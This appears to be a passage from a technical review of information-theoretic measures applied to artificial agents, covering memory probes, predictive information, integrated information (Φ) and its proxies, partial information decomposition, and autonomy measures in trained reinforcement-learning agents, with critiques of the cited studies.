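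The paper uses two controls. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, so a control probe can predict the label only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between labels and states. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. On average, the real probes scored 0.284 higher than the shuffled control for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes beat their controls, so they had picked up something beyond position. The same shuffle would suit an agent whose memory and world both change in a regular way over an episode.

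### Where a game-playing agent thinks it is

In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could predict a reinforcement-learning agent's position from its activations. The agent has to find a staircase in a room of 15 × 15 squares in MiniHack, a set of simple maps based on the computer game NetHack. It earns 1 point for reaching the stairs and loses 0.001 for each step. One version of the room contains three monsters, another has 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random square, and the "ultimate" version has both and is unlit. For each trained agent, the researchers recorded 230,000 pairs of activations and positions and kept 30,000 for testing. The probes predicted the horizontal and vertical coordinates separately.

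The first agent had no LSTM and could see the whole map. Linear probes predicted its coordinates with up to 35.1% accuracy in the ultimate room but only 8.8% in the trap room, where chance was 6.7%. The map shows where the agent is, so the low score in the trap room probably reflects the probe, or how the network encodes position, rather than missing information. This illustrates how far usable information can fall below mutual information.

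The later agents had an LSTM with 512 units and saw only a small square around themselves. Immertreu and colleagues left out positions near the walls, where the view would have revealed the agent's location. The table gives the accuracy of three-layer probes that read the LSTM's cell state, its longer-term memory.

| Room | View of 5 × 5 squares (chance 9.1%) | View of 3 × 3 squares (chance 7.7%) |
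|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.4% | 59.7% |
| Monsters | 67.4% | 54.7% |
| Traps | 47.3% | 36.3% |
| Ultimate | 30.4% | 30.4% |

Linear probes on the cell state did somewhat worse, at 62.2% compared with 67.4% in the best case, so a probe could extract most of the information with little computation.

These accuracies give a rough estimate of R. With a 5 × 5 view, each coordinate has 11 possible values. If all 11 are equally common, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits. A probe that is right 67.4% of the time leaves at most about 1.99 bits of uncertainty, even if its errors are spread evenly over the other ten values, so the memory contains at least about 1.47 bits about the coordinate. If the current view gives no information about the position, R is at least that high.

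But both assumptions are doubtful. An agent heading for a staircase may visit some squares far more often than others, and a probe that always guessed the most common coordinate would then beat 9.1%. The study compares its probes only with uniform chance. Comparing them with a probe given the current view and the number of steps taken so far, as conditional probing does, would have been more informative.

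The accuracies also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The agent with the smaller view scored much higher than the one with the larger view in the plain room, but lower in the monster room. The reported standard deviations for these agents are all below one percentage point, but they come from training the probe ten times on the same agent, so they do not measure how much separately trained agents would differ. Immertreu and colleagues conclude that the agents have developed a world model. The results support the narrower claim that the agents' memory carries usable information about position, but do not show whether the agents use it. To test this, the researchers suggest altering the relevant activations to see if behaviour changes, much as Hintze and Adami did with their knockouts.

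### How much of the past helps to predict the future

A network's memory can be full of information that doesn't help it predict. Dong and colleagues estimated how much information a recurrent network's hidden state Z contains about the past, I(Z;past), and about the future, I(Z;future). I(Z;future) can never exceed I(Z;past), because all the network's information about the future comes from what it has already observed. For their simulated oscillator, they could also calculate the most information about the future that any memory of a given size could hold. They used 18 time steps of past and 18 of future.

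Networks trained without noise fell well short of this optimum when the researchers added noise to their hidden states afterwards. They carried information about the past that did not help with prediction. Networks trained with noise came close to the optimum, and at the same noise level they held more information about both the past and the future. LSTMs were less efficient than simpler recurrent networks, which surprised the researchers.

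Dong and colleagues checked that a different training objective gave similar results. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks trained without noise, because nothing in their training encouraged them to store useful information in a form that withstands it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how easily noise disrupts their memories, rather than a lack of useful information in them.

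They also found that storing less can help when data are scarce. They trained networks on 100 sketches of sheep, recorded as sequences of pen strokes. Information about the future stopped growing once the hidden state held about 4 nats (5.8 bits) about the past, and the networks near that level drew the best new sheep. In experiments with 11 kinds of drawing, noise improved predictions for small training sets. With 5,000 examples of each kind, they could still remove much of the stored information with no noticeable loss. A large amount of information in an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent predicts well.

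For a network that predicts its own inputs, the training loss gives an estimate of predictive information that takes less computation. A language model's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Suppose the loss is 3 bits, and a predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 10 bits. The context then provides at least 7 bits about the next token. If a predictor that uses only the latest token has a loss of 7 bits, the earlier context adds 4 usable bits. This comparison is the predictive counterpart of conditional probing.

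This calculation works for a single token because its entropy is easy to estimate from token counts. Dong and colleagues point out that applying the calculation to a longer future requires the entropy of that whole future, which nobody knows for real data. They instead used InfoNCE, which doesn't need that entropy but has the ceiling set by its batch size.

### Predictive information as a reward

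Some researchers have used predictive information to train agents rather than to analyse them. They nearly always use the one-step version, because, as Zahedi, Ay and Der (2010) explain in *Higher coordination with less control*, no implementation can sample a robot's entire past and future. It has two parts:

I(now;next) = H(next) − H(next|now),

where "now" and "next" stand for two consecutive sensor readings.

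The first term rewards variety in the sensor readings and the second penalises surprise. For example, suppose a wheel has a sensor that distinguishes four positions. If the wheel stands still, both terms are zero. If it jumps to a random position at every step, the result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If it turns steadily through all four positions, the result is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. An agent that maximises this quantity therefore looks for movements that are varied but regular.

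Zahedi, Ay and Der maximised predictive information in simulated chains of two-wheeled robots that were physically linked but could not communicate. Maximising it separately for each wheel produced better coordination than maximising it for each robot, and long chains with simple controllers outperformed shorter chains with more complex ones. The wheels could coordinate because each wheel's sensor detected the pull of its neighbours.

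Combining this reward with an ordinary task reward has had mixed results. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, tested the combination in three simulations. In the first, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, which conflicts with the information reward because a balanced pole hardly moves. Adding a small amount of the information reward sped up early learning but barely changed final performance. The information reward had no noticeable effect on a six-legged robot learning to walk with a well-designed controller.

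The largest benefit came when a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled arena and received no reward until it escaped. With the highest walls, an information reward weighted at 1% cut the average learning time from about 5,000 rounds of updates to about 1,000, but final performance was equal or worse. Rewarding the entropy of the sensor readings alone, without the penalty for surprise, worked at least as well as predictive information in every case. The benefit seems to have come mostly from encouraging the robot to try different movements.

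In *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016) multiplied the rewards for speed and predictive information instead of adding them, so that a robot could not do well on one while ignoring the other. They trained a simulated six-legged robot with 24 controllable joints to walk forward, repeating the training 30 times at each of five weightings. When they rewarded speed alone, more than half of the runs made no real progress. The best, mean and median speeds were all highest when predictive information had a weight of 25%.

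This contrasts with the block game, where Schossau and colleagues also multiplied the rewards but found that one-step predictive information hindered evolution. The two experiments differed in both training method and task. A walking robot can often choose its next movement from the current positions of its joints, and the controller in this experiment had no memory. The block game requires memory, which a one-step measure does not reward.

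Both walking studies also had to simplify the measure to make it computable. The computation needed to estimate predictive information for all sensors together grows exponentially with their number, so Zahedi, Martius and Ay added up the values for 20 random pairs of joint sensors. Montúfar and colleagues reduced each joint sensor to one bit and averaged the values for single sensors over the last 100 steps. Averaging over single sensors takes little computation even for a robot with thousands of them, but it doesn't measure coordination, so two legs that each swing back and forth regularly get the same score whether or not they move in step.

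## What is used in place of integrated information when it cannot be computed?

R and predictive information both depend on how well one set of variables predicts another, so a trained predictor can replace the exact probabilities. Φ is harder to approximate because it is the information lost at a network's weakest cut, and finding that cut exactly requires comparing all possible cuts.

### Why exact Φ stops at about a dozen nodes

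A network of twenty binary nodes has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states. To compute the version of Φ that Albantakis and colleagues used, the researcher has to set the network to each state and observe what follows, many times over if the gates are probabilistic. There are also 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 ways to divide the nodes into two groups, and each division gives two one-way cuts. For every cut, the researcher has to recalculate how each group of nodes constrains the network's past and future. Finding the main complex means repeating all of this for every subset of the network.

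The standard software is PyPhi. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) report that its computing time is proportional to n × 53ⁿ for n nodes, and that its practical limit is about 10 to 12 nodes. On 32 processor cores, a ring of three simple gates took about a second, a ring of five took 16 seconds, and a ring of seven took 2.75 hours. By their formula, going from 12 nodes to 20 would multiply the time by about 100 trillion. One shortcut tries only the cuts that isolate a single node. It reduced the time for seven gates to about 38 minutes, but it can miss the weakest cut, so it gives only an upper limit on Φ.

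Later versions of the theory have made the search longer. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), a cut can divide a system into several parts, each of which loses its inputs, its outputs or both. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 150 such cuts for four nodes and 1,061 for five, and *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes the growth as factorial. The formula has also changed. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) uses a development version of PyPhi whose 2026 formula includes a condition that the 2023 formula lacks. A value of Φ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

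Deep networks add problems that more computing power would not solve. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, note that the calculation treats all states as equally likely beforehand, which is impossible for a variable with an unlimited range, such as the output of a ReLU unit. A tanh unit has a limited range, but that range must still be divided into bins, and Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether Φ stays finite as the number of states grows. The present state alone must also determine the probabilities of the next one. A whole LSTM meets this requirement if its input is held fixed, but a sample of its units usually does not. A transformer's activations at the latest token do not meet it either, because the next step also depends on earlier tokens.

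Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that researchers should call the substitutes proxies rather than approximations. An approximation has a known limit on its error, as Newton's theory does when it predicts a rocket's path. A proxy is more like economic output when it is used to judge a country's standard of living.

Computing exact Φ on a few units from a large layer doesn't avoid the problem, because Φ can change abruptly. Φ is the total information lost at the cut that loses the least per connection. Suppose cut A severs two connections and loses 0.20 bits, while cut B severs eight and loses 0.82. A loses less per connection, so Φ is 0.20. If A's loss rises to 0.21, B loses less per connection and Φ jumps to 0.82. He and colleagues found 849 such jumps in a search through 400 small random networks, and nearly all of them changed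 Φ by at least 25%. They also show that leaving one unit out of the recording can make Φ impossible to determine. In one four-unit network, data from three of the units were compatible with any Φ from 0 to 1.13 bits, however long the recording.

Values for networks of different sizes are also hard to compare. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings in which each node turns on if an odd number of nodes among itself and its next two neighbours are on (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). Mayeux proves that when every node is on, Φ exceeds 26 million for a ring of 20 nodes and 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. Both rings follow the same rule, so the difference in Φ comes only from their size.

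### Subtracting the parts from the whole

The simplest substitute needs only a recording. It compares how well the whole network predicts its own next state with how well each part does:

whole-minus-sum Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; same part next)

For two nodes that start with random values and swap them at every step, this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits, the same as in the earlier calculation. But if two units always hold the same random bit and keep it from one step to the next, the pair carries one bit forward and so does each unit alone, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The calculation subtracts the shared bit twice, although the whole contains it only once. Ten such units would score −9 bits. This is a practical problem for deep networks, where many units often carry the same information.

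The formula that Edlund and colleagues used for the maze animats can't be negative. It equals the whole-minus-sum value plus the amount by which the parts are correlated at a single moment, so the two identical units score 0. However, it can be positive when the units only share an input. Suppose both units read the same sensor, which shows a new random bit at every step. A unit's next value gives no information about its present one, so each unit has one bit of remaining uncertainty, and so does the pair. The formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, even though no information passes between the units or from one step to the next. The whole-minus-sum value is 0, which seems right in this case.

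### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) separates the effects that whole-minus-sum mixes together. It divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, carry about a target Y into four amounts. Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, each source may have some unique information (Un₁ and Un₂), and synergistic information (Syn) is available only from both together:

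I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coins, and Y is again their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ are zero, but the two together determine Y, so Syn = 1 bit. If Y, X₁ and X₂ are instead three copies of one coin, each source alone provides the whole bit, so Red = 1 bit.

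The equations determine all four amounts in these two examples, but in general there are three equations for four unknowns. A researcher has to choose a formula for one of the amounts, usually the redundancy. A common choice is minimum mutual information, the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Suppose one unit records whether a door is open, another records whether a light is on, the two facts are unrelated, and Y is the pair of facts. Each unit carries one bit about Y, so this formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, which is odd because the units record different things. Other formulas give each unit one unique bit and no redundancy or synergy.

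Riedl and Rosas report that many of the competing formulas agree in practice, but that some of the requirements behind them contradict each other, so none is best for every purpose. They also note that minimum mutual information is an upper limit on redundancy. Rearranging the equations gives

Syn = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + Red,

so it is an upper limit on synergy too. A large synergy computed this way could partly be an artefact of the formula, as it is for the door and the light.

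### What R is made of

PID also shows what R measures. Let the sources be an agent's memory M and its sensors S, and let the target be the world E. Then

R = I(E;M|S) = I(E;M,S) − I(E;S)

= (Red + Un_M + Un_S + Syn) − (Red + Un_S)

= Un_M + Syn.

R is therefore the information that only the memory has, plus the information that requires both memory and sensors. This is true for every redundancy formula, because the redundancy cancels.

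In the food example, the sensor is blank and the memory holds the food's side, so R is one bit of unique information. In the example of the file that may have moved between the Berlin and Madrid servers, if the agent's memory holds last week's location and its sensors show whether anyone has moved the file since, R is again one bit, but all of it is synergistic. So the same value of R can come from a memory that is informative by itself or from one that is useless without the current observation.

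The decomposition also explains the negative three-way term in the original definition of R. That term, I(E;M;S), equals Red − Syn. In the faulty wire example, the record of whether the wire flipped the bit provides, on its own, no information about the bit, so there is no redundancy. The wire's output provides 0.19 bits of unique information and the remaining 0.81 bits are synergistic, so the three-way term is −0.81 bits.

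### Following information from one step to the next

PID allows only one target. If the target is a network's whole next state, PID shows which units the information came from but not which units it went to. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends PID by applying its four categories to both the current state and the next state. For example, information that was unique to unit 1 may become redundant, or synergistic information may become unique to unit 2. With four categories before and four after, integrated information decomposition (ΦID) has 16 terms for a pair of units.

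Their first three examples in the table below have the same whole-minus-sum value but work in different ways. The fourth is the pair of identical units.

| Behaviour of two binary units | Whole-minus-sum Φ | The only non-zero ΦID term |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 copies unit 1's last value; unit 1 takes a new random value | 1 bit | Unique to unit 1 → unique to unit 2 |
| Unit 1 becomes the XOR of both; unit 2 takes a new random value | 1 bit | Synergistic → unique to unit 1 |
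| Both take new random values, but match only if they matched before | 1 bit | Synergistic → synergistic |
| Both keep the same random bit | −1 bit | Redundant → redundant |

In the first case, one unit passes a bit to the other, which few people would describe as a whole exceeding its parts. In the third, neither unit carries any information forward on its own, but whether the two units match is preserved. Whole-minus-sum adds nine of the 16 terms and subtracts the redundant-to-redundant term. Mediano and colleagues propose a revised measure that adds this term back, which raises the fourth score from −1 to 0.

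ΦID needs one more choice than PID because its equations provide only 15 constraints for 16 terms, even after the researcher has chosen a redundancy formula. *Beyond integrated information* (2019), which introduced the method, therefore requires a second rule, for information that is redundant at both the earlier and the later time. ΦID also describes statistical relationships in a recording, so the term for information passing from unit 1 to unit 2 can be positive even if unit 1 does not affect unit 2. This can happen when a third unit sends the same signal to both, with a longer delay to unit 2.

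### More than two units

PID has 18 terms for three sources, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. ΦID has the square of each number, or 324 terms for three units. Researchers therefore usually compute ΦID for pairs of units and average the results, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did for attention heads. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, which is manageable.

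Pairwise averages miss any synergy that requires three or more units. Suppose a unit switches on if an odd number of three other units were on, and each of those three is independently on or off with equal probability. The three together determine the fourth unit, but no pair of them carries any information about it, so every pairwise synergy is zero. Averages can also hide synergy within a small group. If only ten of the 1,000 units interact and each of their 45 pairs has one bit of synergy, the average over all pairs is about 0.0001 bits, and the median, which researchers also use, is zero.

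O-information includes interactions of every order but gives only a single number. For n units it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(all units) + Σ [H(one unit) − H(all the others)],

where the sum covers each unit in turn. Positive values mean that redundancy dominates, and negative values mean that synergy does. Three copies of a coin have Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = 1 bit. Two independent coins and their XOR have Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1 bit. If the two groups sit side by side in one network of six units, Ω is 0, which is also the value for six unrelated coins. O-information therefore can't distinguish a network with plenty of both from one with neither. If all the units come from the same moment, it also says nothing about how the network's past affects its future.

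The calculation needs only 2n + 1 entropies, but most of them cover nearly the whole network. Without strong assumptions about the distribution, there are too few samples to estimate them for a wide layer, just as there are too few to estimate the layer's predictive information.

For a summary variable V, such as the total output of a group of agents, Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler test:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(unit now; V later)

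A positive Ψ means that V predicts its own future better than the separate units' contributions can explain. If ten units all hold and keep the same bit as V, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Like whole-minus-sum, the test can miss synergy when there is also a lot of redundancy.

### Infinite networks, evolved vehicles and trained layers

Some researchers have adapted the measures instead of replacing them. In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019) calculated a modified Φ for infinitely large networks of binary units, each of which tends to take the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Their measure includes only the effects of a state, not its causes, and allows any number of steps between the state and its effects. Units outside the group being measured behave normally, whereas in the original theory they are replaced with noise.

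Two simplifications make the calculation possible. All connections within or between given regions have the same strength, so in an infinite network the average activity of each region follows a simple equation. The weakest cut then always isolates a single unit, so there is no need to search for it. In a network with one region, Φ stayed finite except near a critical connection strength of 1, where it grew without limit. At that strength, the units' effects on one another begin to make most of them stay on or most of them stay off.

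Aguilera and Di Paolo then connected an "agent" region, which had internal feedback, to an "environment" region without any. Near the critical point, the agent alone had the higher Φ when its connections to the environment were weak, but the combined system did when they were strong. The boundary of the integrated unit therefore depended on the strength of the coupling. A trained network would again require the search over cuts, because its connections all have different strengths. Aguilera and Di Paolo's suggestion that Φ resembles sensitivity to noise on the cut connections may be easier to apply, since a researcher can inject such noise into any simulated network.

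Pae and Krichmar (2025), in *Integrated Information in Genetically Evolved Braitenberg Vehicles*, used PyPhi on networks with continuous activations. Braitenberg vehicles are simple robots whose light sensors control their wheels. Each simulated robot had two sensors, four interconnected hidden tanh units and two motors. Pae and Krichmar evolved four types of vehicle, two that drive towards a light and two that drive away, with five runs of 1,000 generations for each type. The average Φ of the hidden units fell over the generations in all four types.

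This result fits the task, in which fitness depended on how closely a robot followed the path of an ideal vehicle whose sensors connect directly to its wheels. A good robot therefore needed no memory or feedback. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that many animats solved the easiest block game with Φ = 0. It does not show that integration falls whenever behaviour becomes more purposeful. Even among robots with the same behaviour, one from a late generation had a Φ of 1.45 and another had 0.

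The measurement is also doubtful. Pae and Krichmar split each unit's activations at the median, which can turn tiny variations into apparent changes of state. They estimated the probabilities of 256 possible transitions from 1,000 time steps of ordinary behaviour, instead of setting the units to every possible state. Mayner and colleagues warn that transition probabilities from such recordings may violate PyPhi's assumptions. Some states never occurred, so Pae and Krichmar added an artificial node to account for the missing transitions. If later robots behaved more uniformly and visited fewer states, more transitions would have been missing, which could explain part of the decline in Φ.

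Effective information is a third approach. Marrow and colleagues extend their test of a single connection to whole layers. They set every unit in one layer to an independent random value, then use equal bins to measure the mutual information between that layer and the next. Because the inputs are random, the result describes the connections rather than any particular dataset. They trained small networks on iris flower measurements and on MNIST digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels and limited to five classes. Effective information changed most while the networks were learning fastest, and was generally flat once they had begun to overfit.

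They also subtract the information between every pair of units, one from each layer, from the information between the layers, and call the remainder feedforward integrated information. Like whole-minus-sum, it can be negative because it can subtract the same information more than once. If one binary unit sends its value to two units in the next layer, the layers share one bit but the two pairs share two in total, so the result is −1. The MNIST networks developed higher values than the iris networks, which Marrow and colleagues attribute to the harder task. But the MNIST networks also had more units, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of size.

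The method is hard to apply even to these small networks. The values had settled with ten million random samples. But even with only two bins per unit, the 25 input units of the MNIST network have about 34 million possible patterns, so most of the sampled patterns would occur only once. A layer of 1,000 units would be far too large for the method without further approximations.

### Why a feedforward pass has zero Φ

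Mayner and colleagues prove that Φ is zero for any network in which some node can't reach some other node by following the connections. Such a network always contains two groups of nodes, X and Y, with no connections from X to Y. A one-way cut that blocks signals from X to Y therefore removes nothing, so the loss at that cut is zero. Since Φ is the smallest loss, it is also zero. This result covers feedforward networks, in which signals travel from input to output and never return, because X can be the later layers and Y the earlier ones.

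In *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, Shardlow and Przybyła (2022) apply this reasoning to transformers, in response to a Google engineer's suggestion that the language model LaMDA was sentient. The first layer depends only on outside input, so it can't belong to an integrated group. Once it is excluded, the second layer also depends only on outside input, and one can exclude every layer in turn this way. They add that successive passes through the network communicate only one word at a time, so the whole process of writing text isn't integrated either.

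Their argument about a single pass is sound, but their argument about the whole process is weaker. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits back to the input. This is far less than the traffic inside the network, but it completes a loop, so the proof no longer shows that Φ must be zero. They also point out that integrated information theory applies to physical systems, which here means the computer chips and not the network the chips simulate. A Φ calculated from the network's diagram would therefore not be the quantity that the theory links to consciousness.

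The substitutes can be positive even when exact Φ is zero. Suppose two lamps swap states every second, and a feedforward network has two units that each track one lamp. The whole-minus-sum value for these units is 2 bits, the same as for two nodes that swap values with each other. But the units aren't connected, and their exact Φ is zero. The 2 bits come from the relationship between the lamps. A positive value for a transformer could likewise reflect patterns in the text it reads. One way to check is to change one unit's activation and see whether the other responds at the next step.

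### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues based an objection to integrated information theory on the fact that Φ is zero for feedforward networks. A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be replaced by a feedforward one with a separate layer for each step. Unfolded over ten steps, the two swapping nodes become 11 layers of two nodes, and each node passes its value to the opposite node in the next layer. The final layer gives the same output as the original pair after ten steps, but Φ drops from 2 bits to 0. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains, this means that no particular behaviour has to accompany a high Φ, so behaviour can't directly test the theory's predictions.

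He and colleagues give an exact example with noisy units. A recurrent network of four units and a feedforward chain respond to inputs with identical probabilities, although the recurrent network has a Φ of 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. They prove that, for any chosen delay between input and output, every recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent of this kind, so no number of such input-output tests can distinguish the two.

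One reply is that the theory is about a system's intrinsic causal structure, not its behaviour or computations. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. A feedforward imitation has a different causal structure from the recurrent original, so the theory is consistent, but behaviour still provides no evidence for it. Internal recordings can distinguish the two networks. In He and colleagues' example, observing one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent network after about 17 trials. Such a recording can show which network has the higher Φ, but not that Φ has anything to do with consciousness.

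Another reply is that unfolding a recurrent network can take too many units. The unfolded network needs another copy of its units for every step, so an agent that runs for a million steps would need a million layers. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) notes that some recurrent networks can't realistically be unrolled. When units are scarce, feedback may be the only practical solution, which is also the best explanation of why harder memory tasks produced higher Φ in animats. Φ may then indicate how a system manages with few units, but not what it can do.

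Unfolding is also harder if the network keeps learning. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) cites recent proofs that a feedforward network with fixed weights can't replace every recurrent network whose connections keep changing. The original argument therefore doesn't apply to brains, but it still applies to language models whose weights stay fixed after training. Hoel also extends the objection to other replacements, such as a lookup table that lists the correct output for every input. The same problem arises if a theory's verdict on the table differs from its verdict on the original. If the verdicts match because the two systems behave alike, behavioural evidence can never contradict the theory, and Hoel considers it trivial.

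Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of integrated information theory, which limits how much of this matters for measuring agents. The strong form identifies consciousness with the theory's mathematical quantities in every physical system, while the weak form looks only for measures that correlate with features of consciousness in particular settings. Unfolding is a problem for the strong form because the identity must also hold for the equivalent feedforward network. A correlation can be useful within one kind of system even if someone could build an exception. But it has to be established separately for each proxy and each kind of network because, as Barrett and colleagues note, different proxies often move in opposite directions when the same parameter changes.

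## What did the measures show in trained reinforcement-learning agents?

Two groups have applied information measures directly to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ingel and colleagues measured how much an agent's internal state changes independently and how much it depends on the environment. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) examined whether networks carry more synergistic information when a task requires them to combine inputs (*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*). All the networks had fewer than 100 hidden units.

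### Autonomy and closure

Ingel and colleagues use two measures of autonomy that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008. The letters have new meanings here. S is the agent's internal state (not its sensors), S′ is the internal state one step later, and E is the current state of the world.

A0 = I(S′;S|E)

A* = I(S′;S)

A* is how well the agent's present state predicts its next one, which Albantakis and colleagues measured in animats and called predictive information. A0 is how much the agent's present state adds to that prediction when the state of the world is already known. Ingel and colleagues recommend A0 when the world drives the agent and A* when the agent drives the world.

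Suppose a lamp is on every other second, and compare a light sensor that responds to the lamp with a timer that switches it. Each device's present state determines its next one, so A* = 1 bit for both. The lamp's state determines the device's next state just as well, so A0 = 0 for both. The sensible score is zero for the sensor, which only follows the lamp, and one bit for the timer, which runs by itself. A researcher therefore has to know beforehand whether the device or the lamp is in control to choose the right measure.

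The third measure is non-trivial informational closure:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S)

The second term is zero when the world provides no information about the agent's next state beyond what the agent's present state provides. The agent is then informationally closed. A stopped clock is also closed, but only because its state is unrelated to the world, so its first term is zero too. The sensor and the timer both score 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

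With S and E as the two sources and S′ as the target, partial information decomposition gives

A0 = Un_S + Syn

A* = Un_S + Red

NTIC = Red − Syn

NTIC is therefore A* − A0, so only two of the three measures are independent. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the unique term alone may measure autonomy better than A0, because it is unclear whether information that requires the world's state should count as the agent's own, but they leave the question open.

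### Food in the corners of a grid

Their simpler agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid in which food appeared in the corners. It gained 10 points for reaching the food and lost 1 for every move. At each step, uneaten food vanished with probability d, set to 0.04 in one version and 0.1 in the other. The researchers trained the agent by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating how much reward the current policy will bring and improving the policy. They knew every transition probability, so they could calculate the measures without estimating them from samples. The world's state E was the food's location, which was one of the four corners or nowhere.

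Ingel and colleagues first tried using location as the internal state of this agent, which had no memory. But a location is both a state and a place, and the results were hard to interpret. They then used the set of corners the agent was heading for. To find this set, they froze the food where it was, followed the policy from the agent's location and noted every corner where the agent could end up. The set may contain several corners or none.

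The new state is closer to what people mean by an intention. But its calculation uses the food's location as well as the agent's, so the definition itself creates some overlap between S and E.

When food rarely vanishes (d = 0.04), the best policy is always to go after it, so the food's location determines the agent's destination. The agent's state adds no further information about the destination, and its unique information falls to zero. When d = 0.1, distant food isn't worth the moves needed to reach it. The best policy is then to go only for food that is close enough, so the food's location no longer determines the destination.

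Shared information and NTIC rose during training in both versions. Ingel and colleagues think NTIC more likely rose because the agent's destinations had come to match the food's location than because the agent had internalised its world, which is what a rise would normally suggest. Their reading is the more cautious one for an agent without a memory.

The paper's results section reports a decrease in the autonomy measures, while its discussion describes an increase through most of training and a decrease at the end. The discussion's account fits the definition of the state better. Before training, the agent moves at random and could end up in any corner, so its state is always the full set of four corners. A constant has no entropy, so with fixed starting states every measure must begin at zero and can fall only after it has risen. For d = 0.04, the unique information must have risen from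 zero and then returned to it. The size of the early rise is less certain, because the values in the first half of training changed considerably when Ingel and colleagues chose the starting states at random.

### A pattern to remember

The other agent, the one with the 32-unit LSTM, had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. It gained 1 point for each correct symbol and lost 0.9 for each wrong one. Before each pass through the pattern, the environment hid the symbols with probability h. Ingel and colleagues used 11 values of h from 0 to 1 and, for each value, trained 30 agents from different random starting weights. Every 100 training steps, they paused training and recorded 20 episodes of 30 steps. This gave 600 samples per checkpoint, few enough that the estimates can have a sizeable bias.

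The study used a formula called BROJA to separate the types of information. Under this formula, the agent's state has unique information only if someone who knew the agent's state could make some decision better than someone who knew the world's state. A second formula gave similar results.

It is not clear what the paper used as the agent's state. It gives the state 15 possible values, one for each of 15 equal-width bins, but does not explain how it reduced 32 numbers to one. A variable with 15 values can carry at most 3.9 bits, yet the axes of the paper's plots of unique information run up to 6 bits. The analysis may have binned each unit separately and used the combination of bins as the state. That would allow about 4 × 10³⁷ patterns, of which 600 samples could include only a tiny fraction.

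An agent that always answers 1 is right two-thirds of the time, and the success rate started near that level. In a run with h = 0.9, the success rate rose to nearly 100%, and shared information rose with it. The table gives the correlations over all checkpoints and all 30 agents at each level of hiding. The last two columns give results from a test in which the environment swapped each visible symbol for the other with probability 0.2.

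| Hiding probability h | Correlation of shared information with success | Correlation of unique information with success under noise | Observations altered by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.07 | −0.13 | 18% |
| 0.2 | −0.11 | −0.28 | 16% |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.29 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 4% |
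| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 2% |

The correlations with success make sense. When the pattern is mostly hidden, an agent can do well only if its memory matches the world. This match matters little when the pattern is mostly visible, because the agent can copy what it sees. But the match and success both rise during training, so they would correlate across pooled checkpoints even if they were otherwise unrelated. Comparing different agents at the same checkpoint would have been a stricter test.

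The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Ingel and colleagues expected agents that rely on memory to cope better with false observations, and the paper's abstract describes a strong correlation. But the highest of the nine correlations is 0.36, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance, and six are negative. The highest correlation comes from the condition with the least noise. At h = 0.9, only a tenth of the symbols are visible, and the noise changes a fifth of those. Unless one false symbol disrupts the agent's memory for many steps, success in this test is nearly the same as ordinary success.

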